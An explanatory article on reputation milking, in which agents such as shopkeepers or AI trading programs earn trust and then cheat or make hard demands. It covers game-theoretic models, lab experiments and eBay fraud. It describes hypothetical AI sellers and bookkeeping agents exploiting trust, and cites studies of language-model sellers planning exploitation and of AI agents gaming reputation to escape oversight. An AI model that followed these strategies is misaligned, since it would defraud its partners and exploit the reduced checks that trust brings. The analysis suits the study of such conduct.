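# Reputation milking: agents that build trust and then exploit it

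## What is reputation milking?

Reputation milking means building a good reputation and then behaving badly to profit from the trust it brings. The bad behaviour is usually cheating, but an agent can also use its reputation to demand terms that nobody would accept from a stranger. The agent can be a person, such as a shopkeeper, or a program that trades on its owner's behalf.

Suppose such a program sells printer parts online. Over several months it fills a hundred orders of about $10 each, promptly and well, and every buyer leaves a good rating. A firm that needs a supplier sorts the sellers by rating, finds this one at the top and orders $2,000 worth of parts. The seller takes the payment and ships a box of scrap. The firm chose the wrong seller even though all hundred ratings were true and it read them correctly.

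Human sellers have done much the same. *eBay snafu has customers asking where their miniature mice are* (Moses, 2002) describes Stewart Richardson, a Michigan dealer in ceramic figurines who had sold on eBay for several years and had high ratings. Richardson held a large auction over the New Year of 2002, collected the money and vanished. Officials estimated that more than 100 buyers had lost about $300,000. One buyer had checked the ratings and sent nearly $4,000 without worrying, because Richardson "seemed to have a good reputation". A federal judge later sentenced Richardson to six years and two months in prison, according to GigaLaw's *Man Gets Six Years for Not Delivering eBay Sales* (2006).

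### Reputation, score and selection bar

Writers use "reputation" in two senses. Computer scientists mostly mean a record. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), a paper on learning agents, defines reputation as a record of past behaviour, which others assemble from their own dealings or from gossip. Economists often mean a belief. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), which models a user who pays an AI agent to do tasks, the agent's reputation is the probability the user assigns to the agent being honest and able. The two senses are closely related because people form the belief from the record.

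A *score* is a number that summarizes an agent's past conduct for possible partners, such as the share of its ratings that are good. *Partner choice* is a setting where agents choose whom to deal with, usually based on past conduct. The *selection bar*, written s\*, is the lowest score at which others will still deal with the agent, and it may vary with the job. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a proposal for how AI agents should hand tasks to one another, separates an agent's public history from the hiring party's private threshold, so an agent with a high overall reputation can still fall short for a high-stakes task.

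An agent whose score is above the required minimum can cheat and still be trusted. For example, if buyers accept any seller with at least 90 per cent good ratings, a seller with 100 good ratings out of 100 can cheat eleven times in a row and still be accepted.

### Two games

A *betrayal* is a single act in which an agent cheats a counterpart that trusted it. Two small games isolate the temptation to betray. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, the game's term for betraying. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

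| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. B faces the same choice, so two self-interested players who meet once both defect and get 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had cooperated. Repeated play can change this because players can reward or punish earlier behavior. A player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 points now, which makes sense only if a good reputation earns back more than that later.

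The trust game is closer to an ordinary purchase. The buyer first chooses whether to pay. If the buyer pays, the seller then decides whether to deliver what it promised. The sale payoffs below come from *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a market with language models as buyers and sellers.

| Buyer | Seller | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
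|---|---|---|---|
| declines | makes no sale | 0 | 0 |
| pays for high quality | delivers high quality | 4 | more than 0 |
| pays for high quality | delivers low quality | 6 | −4 |

Only the seller can betray here, and the buyer can only protect itself by refusing the deal. In a single encounter, the seller gains 6 by betraying the buyer and 4 by dealing honestly, so the seller prefers to betray. A buyer who expects this refuses, and both miss out on an honest trade that would have left them better off.

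In a longer relationship, the value of later sales holds the seller back, and that value depends on the seller's patience. The *discount factor* β is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of a payoff of 1 received one round later. With β = 0.9, a profit of 4 is worth 3.6 now if it comes in the next round and 3.24 if it comes in the round after that. β can also represent the probability that there will be a next round.

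Suppose one betrayal ends the seller's business for good. Honest trade is then worth 4 + 4β + 4β² + ⋯ = 4/(1 − β), while cheating earns 6 once and nothing afterward. Honesty therefore pays whenever β is at least 1/3, so even a fairly impatient seller has reason to stay honest.

A seller has more to gain from cheating on an unusually large order. Suppose one order is k times the usual size and all later orders are the usual size. A seller who cheats on the large order gets 6k, while one who fills it honestly gets 4k now and 4β/(1 − β) from later trade. Cheating is more profitable when k exceeds 2β/(1 − β), which is 18 for a seller with β = 0.9 and 198 for one with β = 0.99. The $2,000 order for printer parts was 200 times the usual size, so even the seller with β = 0.99 would gain by cheating on it.

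### Three patterns

Richardson's fraud was a *single cash-in*, with years of good conduct followed by one round of theft and then departure. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, a study of cheating in simulated marketplaces, Kerr and Cohen (2009) call this weakness "exit" and say it is extremely difficult to combat, because a seller who is leaving no longer needs a good reputation. If the agent knows which round is the last and betrays its partner in that round, this is called *endgame defection*.

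Other agents exploit their reputation, rebuild it and exploit it again. In *Maintaining vs. milking good reputation when customer feedback is inaccurate* (Mir Djawadi, Fahr and colleagues, 2018), 206 students played a service provider whose price depended on its last three ratings. The price was 75 with three good ratings and fell by 10 for each bad one. Good service cost the provider 50 and poor service 35. Some students gave good service until all three ratings were good, then gave poor service at the top price, and returned to good service as soon as a bad rating appeared.

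Students milked their reputations even though doing so was no more profitable than the best constant strategy. If customers never misjudged the service, one cycle would take four rounds and earn 40 + 15 + 15 + 15 = 85, while four rounds of constant good service would earn 100. The experiment's simulated customers did make mistakes, at four different combinations of error rates, but for each combination either constant good service or constant poor service was at least as profitable as any cycle. Milking is more profitable under other conditions, which economic models identify.

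In the remaining pattern, which Kerr and Cohen call *value imbalance*, the seller is honest on small deals and cheats on large ones. This requires neither an exit nor a recovery, and it works where every deal counts equally towards the score. After shipping the box of scrap, the printer-parts seller still has 100 good ratings out of 101 and can carry on under the same name. Kerr and Cohen tested such sellers against the Beta Reputation System, which estimates a seller's honesty from its counts of honest and dishonest sales. The cheaters kept their ratio of honest to dishonest sales above a set minimum and earned about 26 per cent more than honest sellers. Kerr and Cohen picked that minimum arbitrarily and did not tune it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that an AI agent could similarly inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

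### How milking differs from other reputation fraud

A milker's good record is real, while other frauds falsify a record or escape a bad one. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru sort these other frauds by method in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*. In self-promotion, an agent raises its own score with invented praise, often from accounts it controls. In slander, it lowers a rival's score with false complaints. In whitewashing, or *identity reset*, it drops a damaged identity and returns under a new one.

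A small amount of invented praise can be enough to make an agent look trustworthy. Public registries where AI agents rate one another have been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, under a proposed standard named ERC-8004. *AgentValve* (2026), a design for safer payments between such agents, reports measurements in which a single top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90. An agent that passes the threshold through invented praise is not reputation milking, because it never did the good work that the rating implies.

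The distinction affects which defences work. A platform can fight both invented praise and slander by requiring proof that a deal took place. That check would not stop the printer-parts seller, whose hundred deals all took place and went well.

Agents can easily combine milking with identity reset. One of Kerr and Cohen's simulated sellers trades honestly for 45 days, cheats for 15, and then opens a new account to escape the punishment. Hoffman and colleagues note that where newcomers have to earn a good score first, whitewashers must start by behaving honestly for a while, and that other researchers call such attackers "traitors".

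### Why partner choice cuts both ways

Partner choice is a strong incentive to behave well. Buyers can move their business from bad sellers to those with good records, without any court or regulator. Mir Djawadi and colleagues point to restaurant guides that list the best-rated places first, so a good rating brings more customers, or a higher price from each. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic model of markets for AI agents, includes this incentive by making an agent's volume of business depend on its score and the depth of its track record.

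A seller with a good reputation attracts more buyers, so it has more people to cheat. The top-rated seller may be holding many buyers' money at once. Trust can also reduce supervision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a scheme that caps the value of transactions and requires oversight for agents that have earned little trust, but lets agents with high reputations operate with minimal intervention.

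More business does not by itself make betrayal more attractive, though. If the seller in the earlier trust game gets ten orders a round instead of one, cheating on all ten gains it 20 instead of 2, but also puts 40 a round of future profit at risk instead of 4. Honesty is still the better choice from β = 1/3 upwards. Betrayal becomes more attractive when the seller can take more in the course of one betrayal than a normal round would offer, or when it has little future profit left to lose.

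Slow feedback lets a seller take more. In Kerr and Cohen's marketplace, buyers learn whether a seller has cheated them only 14 days after paying, and until then the seller can keep cheating without hurting its score. With a delay of 14 rounds in the trust game, honesty is the better strategy only if β¹⁴ is at least 1/3, which requires a β of at least about 0.92. Richardson had a longer delay, since the auction closed on 4 January and customers began to post warnings on 22 January, five days after the disappearance. On 23 January, a satisfied buyer from a different auction was still praising the packaging.

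An unusually large order has the same effect, and a score doesn't limit the order's size. *AgentValve* points out that a software buyer may put an arbitrarily large sum at risk if it turns a seller's global score directly into a decision to pay.

### What counts as evidence of milking

An agent can have a mixed record of good and bad acts without milking its reputation. Honest agents make mistakes, and some dishonest ones cheat without any plan. For example, Kerr and Cohen's marketplace includes sellers that cheat on half their sales at random, regardless of their rating.

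Suppose two sellers each deliver junk one time in four over the long run. One cheats at random, and the other is a milker that cheats only when its last three ratings are all good. Their totals would look the same, but their behavior differs once the sales are grouped by the ratings on display at the time. The milker always delivers junk when its last three ratings are all good and never does when one of them is bad. The random cheat delivers junk a quarter of the time in both cases.

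So the test is whether the agent's conduct depends on its own standing or on the time left. Mir Djawadi and colleagues require the first of these. They count a strategy as milking only if the provider's choice of quality varies with its current ratings, which rules out always serving well and always serving badly. They compared each student's 40 choices with a list of candidate strategies and set aside 42 students who fitted two or more about equally well. Of the other 164, they classed 47 as milkers, 103 as always serving well and 14 as always serving badly. The pattern also appears in the raw choices. Where ratings were most accurate, students chose good service 79 per cent of the time on average when their last three ratings were all good, and 86 to 92 per cent when one of the three was bad.

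The experimenters also tried to keep students from changing their behaviour because the game was about to end. After round 40, a die roll decided whether each student would play another round, so nobody could be sure round 40 was the last. Behaviour over the first 35 rounds also did not differ significantly from behaviour over all 40. The milking was therefore a response to ratings rather than to the approaching end of the game.

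Field data are harder to interpret. Lei and colleagues cite a finding by the economists Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu that negative feedback on eBay sellers rises by 44 per cent before they leave the site. Sellers who exploit their reputation before leaving would produce that rise, but so would sellers whose business was failing for some other reason and who left because of the complaints. A seller's high standing is also ambiguous evidence, because a popular seller may be overworked and its service may get worse without any intent to exploit anyone.

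An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing only the displayed score, or only the announced number of rounds, and checking whether the agent's behavior changes. Asking the agent about its plans is a weaker test. Lei and colleagues did this with their language-model sellers before each move, but the answers are evidence of intent, which a seller may or may not act on when it makes the sale.

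## Why do economic models predict that reputations will be built and then spent?

Economic models of reputation usually assume that buyers do not know which of two types a seller is. A *committed type* always behaves well, whatever it could gain by cheating, while an *opportunistic type* behaves well only when that is profitable. Buyers cannot tell the two apart while both behave well, so an opportunist can win trust by imitating a committed seller and profit from that trust later. Whether it does so once or repeatedly depends largely on how much of its past buyers can see.

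### Cooperation until the end is near

Without such doubt, a known last round is enough to prevent cooperation. Suppose two self-interested players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 1,000 times. In round 1,000 they have no later rounds to consider, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 999 can change that, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each ends up with 1,000 points instead of the 3,000 they would have earned by always cooperating.

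People in experiments commonly do better than this by cooperating for at least part of the game. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a small doubt about the other player's type can explain this cooperation. In the model, player B thinks player A is almost certainly an opportunist but might be able to play only *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. A tit-for-tat player is a conditionally committed type, since it never betrays a partner who cooperates. Both players see every past move. A's reputation is the probability B assigns to A being a tit-for-tat player.

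If A defects after B has cooperated, B knows that A is an opportunist, because a tit-for-tat player would not have defected. Both players then defect for the rest of the game, so A gets one good round followed by the poor payoff of mutual defection. B also has a reason to cooperate. By cooperating until A first defects, B does well in every remaining round if A plays tit-for-tat and loses out in only one round if A does not. When many rounds remain, even a small chance that A plays tit-for-tat outweighs that loss.

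Kreps and colleagues turned this into a bound. They scaled the payoffs so that mutual defection pays 0 and mutual cooperation pays 1, while a betrayer gets a and the victim gets b, which is negative. Let q be A's reputation and n the number of rounds left. Betrayal brings A at most a in total. Cooperation brings at least b in the current round, if B happens to defect, and at least q(n − 2) + 3b − a afterwards. Cooperation is therefore better for A whenever

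n > (2a − 4b + 2q)/q.

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 has a = 2 and b = −1/2 on this scale. If A's reputation is 10 per cent, A is certain to return B's cooperation as long as more than 62 rounds remain. If it is only 1 per cent, the threshold is 602 rounds. Neither threshold depends on the game's length, so in a game of 10,000 rounds an opportunist with a reputation of 1 per cent protects it for more than 9,000 rounds. Kreps and colleagues do not fully solve the last stretch, where play is complicated, but the opportunist certainly defects in the final round if it has not done so before.

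These bounds overstate how early defection starts. In an example from Kreps and colleagues, B is certain that A plays tit-for-tat. The formula then allows defection in the last ten rounds, although B should defect only in the last one.

Cooperation can arise even if B knows that A is an opportunist, as long as A is not sure that B knows. A then imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving B, and B pretends to be deceived because B also benefits from cooperation. The kind of doubt matters, however. If B suspects only that A might enjoy mutual cooperation for its own sake, and everyone knows that B does not enjoy it in that way, both players defect throughout. If each player has this suspicion about the other, cooperation becomes possible but is not guaranteed.

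Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model directly in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well. Other experiments, which Mir Djawadi and colleagues review, used trust games with two stages. Buyers in the second stage could see how a seller had behaved in the first, but no later buyer would see how the seller behaved in the second. This put sellers in much the same position as an eBay seller who has already decided to leave the site. Sellers who had been very trustworthy in the first stage returned significantly less in the second.

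### Waiting for the most valuable lie

Every round in that model has the same stakes, so an opportunist has little reason to betray before the end, but in real dealings the stakes vary. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied an agent who must decide whether to trust another who may be a friend or an enemy. An enemy would make the same promises as a friend, so the agent can judge reliability only by conduct. An enemy therefore gives accurate and useful information until a lie is worth more than the credibility it would destroy, and then lies.

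Suppose an enemy advises the same listener in every round. Nine matters in ten are small, and the enemy gains 1 by lying about them and loses 1 by telling the truth. One in ten is large, and the gain and loss are 50. The listener believes every report until one turns out to be false and then never listens again. A lie about a small matter therefore gains the enemy 1 and nothing afterward. With a discount factor of β = 0.9, telling the truth is worth about 18, even after the immediate loss of 1, because it preserves the chance of a large lie later. The enemy tells the truth about small matters, often for many rounds, and lies as soon as a large one comes up.

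The strategy requires a listener who later learns whether each report was accurate, since otherwise true reports would not build trust. It also works best on a listener who is equally trusting whatever the stakes. A more careful listener would be most sceptical when the stakes are highest, because that is when an enemy would choose to lie. The seller of printer parts followed the same strategy.

### When old betrayals drop out of sight

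An opportunist in either of these models can exploit the other player's trust only once, because the betrayal proves that it is an opportunist and the other player remembers. Mell (2011), in *Re-Thinking Reputation*, points out that real reputations often recover, and that economic models seldom reproduce this because they assume everyone knows the whole history.

Occasional errors in what people observe do not fully solve the problem. A bad outcome no longer proves cheating, so a reputation can survive it. But Mell recounts a result by Cripps and colleagues that such a reputation must still collapse in the very long run. As customers become more certain that they are dealing with a committed type, each bad outcome changes their minds less. Cheating therefore does less and less damage to an opportunist's reputation, until the opportunist can no longer resist. For reputations to rise again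 after a collapse, something else has to change, such as customers seeing only part of the past.

*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) solves a simple case of such a model, which the economist Qingmin Liu developed. A firm chooses high or low effort. Each round, a new customer deals with the firm once and orders either a customized or a standard product. Each cell gives the firm's payoff, then the customer's.

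| | Customer orders customized | Customer orders standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm gives high effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Firm gives low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort always earns the firm 1 more in the current round. A customer prefers the customized product if the chance of high effort is at least one half. In this simple case, customers see only what the firm did in the previous round, and they initially believe the firm is at least as likely to be committed as opportunistic.

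An opportunistic firm with β above 1/2 can then go through the following cycle:

1. The last act on view is good. The customer orders the customized product, and the firm gives low effort and earns 3.
2. The next customer sees the low effort and knows that the firm is an opportunist, because a committed firm would never have done this. The firm now gives high or low effort with equal probability, so the customer has no reason to prefer either product. The customer orders the customized one with probability (2β − 1)/(2β), which is 4/9 when β = 0.9.
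3. This continues until the firm happens to give high effort. The next customer sees a good act and nothing else, and the cycle starts again.

On average, the opportunist has a bad record in two rounds out of three, and it cheats every customer who sees a good one. Customers know that opportunists do this, but it is still reasonable for them to trust a good record because they also know that a firm with one is quite likely to be committed.

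If the firm starts with a good record, the cycle is worth an average of 2 a round to it, the same as it would earn by giving high effort every time. Customers' caution after a bad act cancels what the firm gained by cheating, so an opportunistic firm can milk its reputation here but does just as well by staying honest.

Firms cannot stay honest forever if customers must pay to see a firm's past behavior, as Liu (2006) assumes in *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics*. If every firm always behaved well, customers would learn nothing from the records, so nobody would pay for them, and firms could then cheat freely. Liu shows that every equilibrium is cyclical for a wide class of games and information costs, and calls this pattern "reputation renewal".

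In these equilibria, customers choose at random how many past rounds to pay to see, so some look back further than others. Even a short search finds a betrayal that has just happened, but each later good act pushes it one round further back, and fewer customers look far enough to see it. Eventually it lies beyond the longest search that any customer buys. The published version of *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* (Liu 2011) shows that an opportunistic firm builds its reputation only up to this point. More good conduct could not make its record look any better, and the firm exploits the customers who trust it most. It then starts to rebuild.

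Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, drop the fee and let each customer see a fixed number of the firm's latest acts. In an earlier version described by Mailath and Samuelson, customers do not see what previous customers chose. The firm can set quality anywhere between 0 and 1, but an opportunist supplies either the quality a committed firm would supply or the lowest possible. When every visible act is good, it supplies the lowest quality. It then chooses between the two levels at random until every visible act is good again.

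Customers who can see a betrayal are certain the firm is an opportunist, yet they trust it more as it rebuilds its record. Suppose customers see the firm's last four acts, and the only bad one was four rounds ago. The firm is one good act away from a clean record, so it has a strong reason to deliver good quality now, and the current customer can buy with some confidence. The next customer sees four good acts, cannot tell the firm from a committed one, and gets the lowest quality. Liu and Skrzypacz call this a "reputation bubble" because informed customers profit from the rising trust at the expense of the uninformed ones who come after them.

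The bubble also makes betrayal less costly for the firm, because some of its trade returns before its record is clean. If the visible record is longer than a certain minimum, a very patient opportunist earns nearly as much as it would if it could commit to good quality in advance, whatever its past behavior.

### Cycles when the whole record is public

Cycles can also arise without limited records. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) assumes that buyers see the outcome of every past deal, and it includes no committed type. Every seller would gain by cheating a buyer who has just trusted it. Sellers differ only in how much they would gain, because honest work costs some more than others, and buyers do not know a given seller's cost. An earlier draft (Pei, 2019) defends the assumption that every seller would gain by cheating as more realistic, since all firms can save money by cutting quality.

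If even the best seller sometimes cheats, cheating no longer proves that a seller is one of the worse ones. Buyers think less of a seller that cheats, but good work can raise their opinion again. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, a high-cost seller mixes good and bad work until buyers are nearly certain that it has the lowest cost. It then cheats for sure, loses some of its reputation and starts again. Its reputation depends only on how many times it has done good and bad work, much as an online rating does.

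The trust game in which cheating pays a seller 6 and honesty pays 4 shows how much this can be worth. Add a second kind of seller, for which honest work is more expensive and pays only 2, and suppose that a buyer gains as much from an honest deal as it loses from a dishonest one. If buyers knew that a seller was of the expensive kind, it could average at most 2 a round. To find its maximum when they do not know, divide all the seller's payoffs by 6, so that cheating pays 1 and honesty pays 1 − θ, where θ is the cost of honest work. Write θ₁ for the lowest cost that buyers think possible and γ for the smallest chance of honesty at which they will trade. For a very patient seller, Pei's formula gives

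maximum average payoff = (1 − γθ) × (1 − θ₁)/(1 − γθ₁).

Here θ = 2/3, θ₁ = 1/3 and γ = 1/2, so the result is 0.533, or 3.2 in the original units. The expensive seller earns this by delivering honestly in about 40 per cent of rounds and cheating in another 40 per cent, while buyers refuse to deal in the remaining 20 per cent. These percentages give later rounds less weight. Buyers have to refuse sometimes because otherwise the cheaper seller could average 5 by copying this equal mix of honesty and cheating, and it can earn at most 4 in any equilibrium. The formula does not include the number of cheap sellers, so the result holds as long as there might be one.

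These cycles stop once a seller has cheated too often or has done so much good work that its reputation is perfect. Pei's results describe only the best equilibria for the seller. In others, buyers never trust anyone and no reputation forms, which Pei acknowledges as a limitation. In this model, therefore, repeated milking can occur even when the record is fully public, but it does not have to.

Buyers may also see the whole record and misread it. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model by Jehiel and Samuelson in which buyers count a firm's good and bad acts but wrongly assume that each type of firm behaves well with a fixed probability, whatever its current standing. A patient opportunist behaves well until buyers trust it, then cheats whenever it can do so without driving them away. It behaves well the rest of the time, so buyers go on trusting it indefinitely. The value-imbalance cheaters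 that Kerr and Cohen simulated kept their cheating within a similar limit.

An agent's effort can rise and fall without betraying anyone's trust. *Reputation and Earnings Dynamics* (Jovanovic and Prat, 2020) models a worker whose output is public but whose effort is hidden, and whom employers pay in advance according to the output they expect. The worker dislikes risk and can neither borrow nor save. When effort and pay are low, the worker needs money now and cares less about the future, so building a reputation seems less worthwhile than when pay is high. Effort can therefore alternate between high and low. Employers foresee this pattern and adjust pay to match, so they are not deceived.

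### A record of two acts or three

A simple example shows why the number of visible acts matters. An agent's *record window* is the set of its latest acts that others can see. If every act in a seller's window is good, buyers offer it a large deal, on which it earns 3 by being honest or 8 by betraying them. If the window contains a betrayal, they offer only a small deal, on which it earns 1 by being honest or 2 by betraying them.

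A seller that is always honest gets only large deals and earns 3 a round. A milker cheats on a large deal and then behaves honestly on small ones until the cheating is no longer in the window.

| Record window | Milker's payoffs in one cycle | Milker's average | Honest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 acts | 8, 1, 1 | 10/3, about 3.33 | 3 |
| 3 acts | 8, 1, 1, 1 | 2.75 | 3 |

Lengthening the window from two acts to three makes honesty the better choice for a patient seller. The seller gains 5 immediately from a betrayal, then loses 2 in every round the betrayal remains visible. The total loss is 4 over two rounds, which is less than the gain, and 6 over three, which is more.

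Those costs come later, so they weigh less with an impatient seller. With a window of three, honesty is the best choice only if 2(β + β² + β³) is greater than 5, which requires a β of more than about 0.91. Sellers with β between about 0.72 and 0.91 do best by milking in cycles. Those with a lower β do not find rebuilding worthwhile, so they cheat on the large deal and on every small deal after it. With a window of two, no amount of patience makes honesty the best choice, because 2(β + β²) is always less than 4. Sellers with β above 1/2 milk in cycles, and those below it cheat all the time.

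The window has to be longer when the temptation is greater. If betrayal on a large deal paid 12 instead of 8, the immediate gain would be 9, and even the most patient seller would milk its reputation unless its betrayals stayed visible for at least five rounds. But longer windows also prolong the punishment of honest sellers who make a mistake.

The buyers in this example follow a fixed rule, whereas those in Liu and Skrzypacz's model work out what the firm is likely to do next. Buyers who reasoned this way and faced a window of two would realize that a milker cheats once its record is clean. They would keep offering large deals only if they thought enough sellers with clean records were committed. They might also offer a medium-sized deal to a seller close to a clean record, which would make rebuilding cheaper and milking more attractive. So a window of three would not always prevent milking,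 even by the most patient sellers.

### Why students milked at a loss

Milking is attractive in the example because the last good act before a clean record is worth much more than the ones before it. If every good act were worth the same, good conduct would be worthwhile either at every level of reputation or at none, so a seller would have no reason to behave differently with a high reputation than with a low one.

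Mell gives an example with a college that can put effort into teaching or not. Each new student asks one recent graduate about one of the college's last four acts, and works hard only if the answer is good. Saving effort raises the college's payoff by 1 now, but it also raises the chance of a bad answer by a quarter in each of the next four rounds, and a student who does not work hard lowers the college's payoff by 2. With discount factor β, the expected loss is (β + β² + β³ + β⁴)/2, whatever the rest of the record looks like. The college therefore always makes an effort if β is above about 0.74 and never does if it is below. Mell obtains cycles only when students ask several graduates, though not all of them. A student then works hard if at least half the answers are good, so the value of one more good act depends on the other acts in the record. These results do not require a committed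 type, because students expect the college to go on as it has done.

In an experiment by Mir Djawadi and colleagues, every rating had the same effect on the provider's price. A good rating instead of a bad one earned the provider 10 more in each of the next three rounds, while good service cost 15 more than poor service. How profitable good service was depended on how reliably customers could tell it from poor service, and the experimenters varied this across four groups of 49 to 53 students.

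| Chance of a good rating after good service | Chance of a good rating after poor service | Average later gain from good service | Best strategy | Milkers among classified students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 27 | always good | 14 of 49 |
| 95% | 30% | 19.5 | always good | 10 of 43 |
| 70% | 5% | 19.5 | always good | 11 of 37 |
| 70% | 30% | 12 | always poor | 12 of 35 |

The gains in the table count later money in full, which is reasonable for a game that took about half an hour. For a provider that discounts the future by a factor β, Mir Djawadi and colleagues prove that constant good service is best if 10d(β + β² + β³) is at least 15, where d is the difference between the two chances of a good rating. Otherwise, constant poor service is best. In the most accurate group, good service is best for any β above 0.73.

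The students took part at the University of Paderborn in June 2014 and were paid according to their results, earning €12.50 on average. Each started with two good ratings and one bad one. In each group, between 23 and 34 per cent of the classified students milked their reputation. Of the 47 milkers, 42 gave poor service only when all the ratings they took into account were good. Half of these 42 looked at all three ratings, while the others seem to have looked at only the last one or two.

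Milking did not cost most of them much. The 42 finished with an average of about 985 to 999 units of the game's currency, depending on how many ratings they considered, compared with 998 for all 206 students. Mir Djawadi and colleagues estimate that the milkers lost roughly 220 units compared with the best strategy. The price rule implies a smaller loss. In the group with the most accurate ratings, a provider that gives poor service only after three good ratings should average about 20.6 units a round in the long run, while one that always gives good service should average 23.5, a difference of about 115 units over 40 rounds.

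The students made mistakes in favour of both good and poor service. In the group with the least accurate ratings, where constant poor service would have earned the most, 18 of the 35 classified students always gave good service and only 5 always gave poor service. Good service was also less common in the second and third groups than in the first, although it was the best choice in all three. The students seem to have reacted to how easily they might get away with poor service.

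Mir Djawadi and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much a bad rating reduces later income. The students may also have been following a habit that makes sense in real markets, many of which give special rewards for a spotless record. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Its customers were also simulated, and students might have been more reluctant to cheat real people.

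## Can a good reputation be cashed in through hard demands?

The opportunists in these models profit by delivering less than their partners expected. An agent can also profit by raising its price once its partners depend on it, even if it delivers everything it promised. This is also reputation milking if the partners came to depend on the agent because they trusted it to treat them fairly.

### A low price first, then a high one

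Dependence often comes from a *switching cost*, which is what a customer loses by moving to another supplier. Suppose an AI agent has kept a firm's accounts for a year. It holds the firm's records and has learned the firm's habits, so a replacement would need time and money to catch up.

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) reviews the economics of switching costs. In its simplest model, two equally efficient sellers compete for a customer who buys once in each of two periods. Neither seller can commit in the first period to a price for the second.

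Suppose a service costs each of two sellers 10 a period to provide, and switching costs the customer 3. In the second period the rival cannot profitably charge less than 10, so the current supplier can charge just under 13 and keep the customer. Both sellers foresee this profit of 3 and compete for it in the first period, which drives the first price down to 7. The customer pays 20 in total, as it would if switching were free. Even a customer who does not foresee the increase pays 20, because competition has lowered the first price.

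A seller with a reputation for fairness can use it to collect more money by raising its price later. Suppose customers trust one seller to charge 10 in both periods and expect its rivals to charge 7 and then 13. The trusted seller can open at 10 because customers expect to pay 20 either way. If it then asks for 13, the customer pays rather than switch, and the seller collects 23, which is 3 more than the customer expected to pay. The seller has broken no agreement, since the two sides never agreed on a second price.

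### Hold-up

A similar problem arises when one side invests in something that has little value outside the relationship, and the other side can then demand better terms. Economists call this *hold-up*. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, give the example of a printing press installed for a publisher, who pays its owner $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and the investment in it another $4,000, so the owner just breaks even.

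Once the press is in place, the next-best customer would pay at most $3,500. The publisher can therefore cut its payment to just above $3,500, and the owner does better to accept than to refuse. The owner may also be able to exploit the publisher, who would lose heavily if the presses stopped. The owner could demand more than $5,500 and blame breakdowns or high maintenance costs, which the publisher would find hard to disprove.

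Klein and colleagues define opportunism as an unexpected failure to fulfil a contract, so the publisher in their example breaks a promise. Hold-up can also occur without a breach, when a demand exploits a gap in the contract. Peter Klein's *That Great Klein (1996) Paper* (2009) summarizes later work by Benjamin Klein, in which firms deliberately leave such gaps because filling them would cost more than it was worth.

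A contract can also become harsh when circumstances change. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, at cost plus 17.6 per cent. Demand then rose sharply, and Fisher began producing many more bodies for each dollar of capital. According to Klein and colleagues, General Motors found the agreed price intolerable and bought the rest of Fisher in 1926. Later archival research disputes their account.

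One argument is that the prospect of future business can prevent hold-up if a trusted firm earns a premium over its costs, and the present value of that future premium exceeds what the firm could gain by exploiting its partner once. In this argument, the firm's reputation is like a bond that it forfeits if it behaves opportunistically.

With a discount factor of β = 0.9, a premium of 1 per round, starting next round, is worth 9 now. If the bookkeeping agent can gain 3 by making a hard demand of one customer, restraint is worthwhile only if its reputation brings in a premium of at least 1/3 per round. If it can make the same demand of 20 customers at once, the gain is 60 and the necessary premium rises to about 6.7 per round.

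An agent that is still growing may well expect that much from new customers, but one that has stopped growing may not, even though it has the most customers to exploit. Farrell and Klemperer describe a similar effect among sellers that must charge everyone the same price. Those with many existing customers care more about profiting from them than about attracting new ones, so they charge more.

### A reputation for stubbornness

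An agent can attract partners with a reputation for fairness, but it wins concessions from them through a reputation for stubbornness. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, model two players who must divide a sum of 1 and gain less from it the longer they take to agree. Each player might be an *obstinate type*, which always demands the same share and refuses anything less. An ordinary player can imitate this type by naming a share and holding out for it.

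Bargaining then becomes a contest of endurance, because a player who gives in reveals that it was bluffing. Each ordinary player gives in at random, at a rate that makes the other just willing to wait. If players A and B demand shares a and b that add up to more than 1, and r is B's rate of impatience, then

A's rate of giving in = r(1 − a)/(a + b − 1).

The top of the fraction is what B loses by waiting to accept A's offer, and the bottom is what B gains if A gives in first. The longer A holds out, the more B suspects that A is obstinate. This suspicion grows slowly if A rarely gives in, because holding out is then weak evidence of obstinacy. In equilibrium, the two players must become certain of each other's obstinacy at the same moment, so the player whose reputation would grow too slowly has to give in at the very start with some probability.

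This is why greedy demands weaken a player. Suppose A and B are equally impatient, each thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the other is obstinate, and B demands 0.6.

| A's demand | Who may give in at once | Probability | A's average payoff if it is bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | A | 90% | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | B | 60% | 0.46 |

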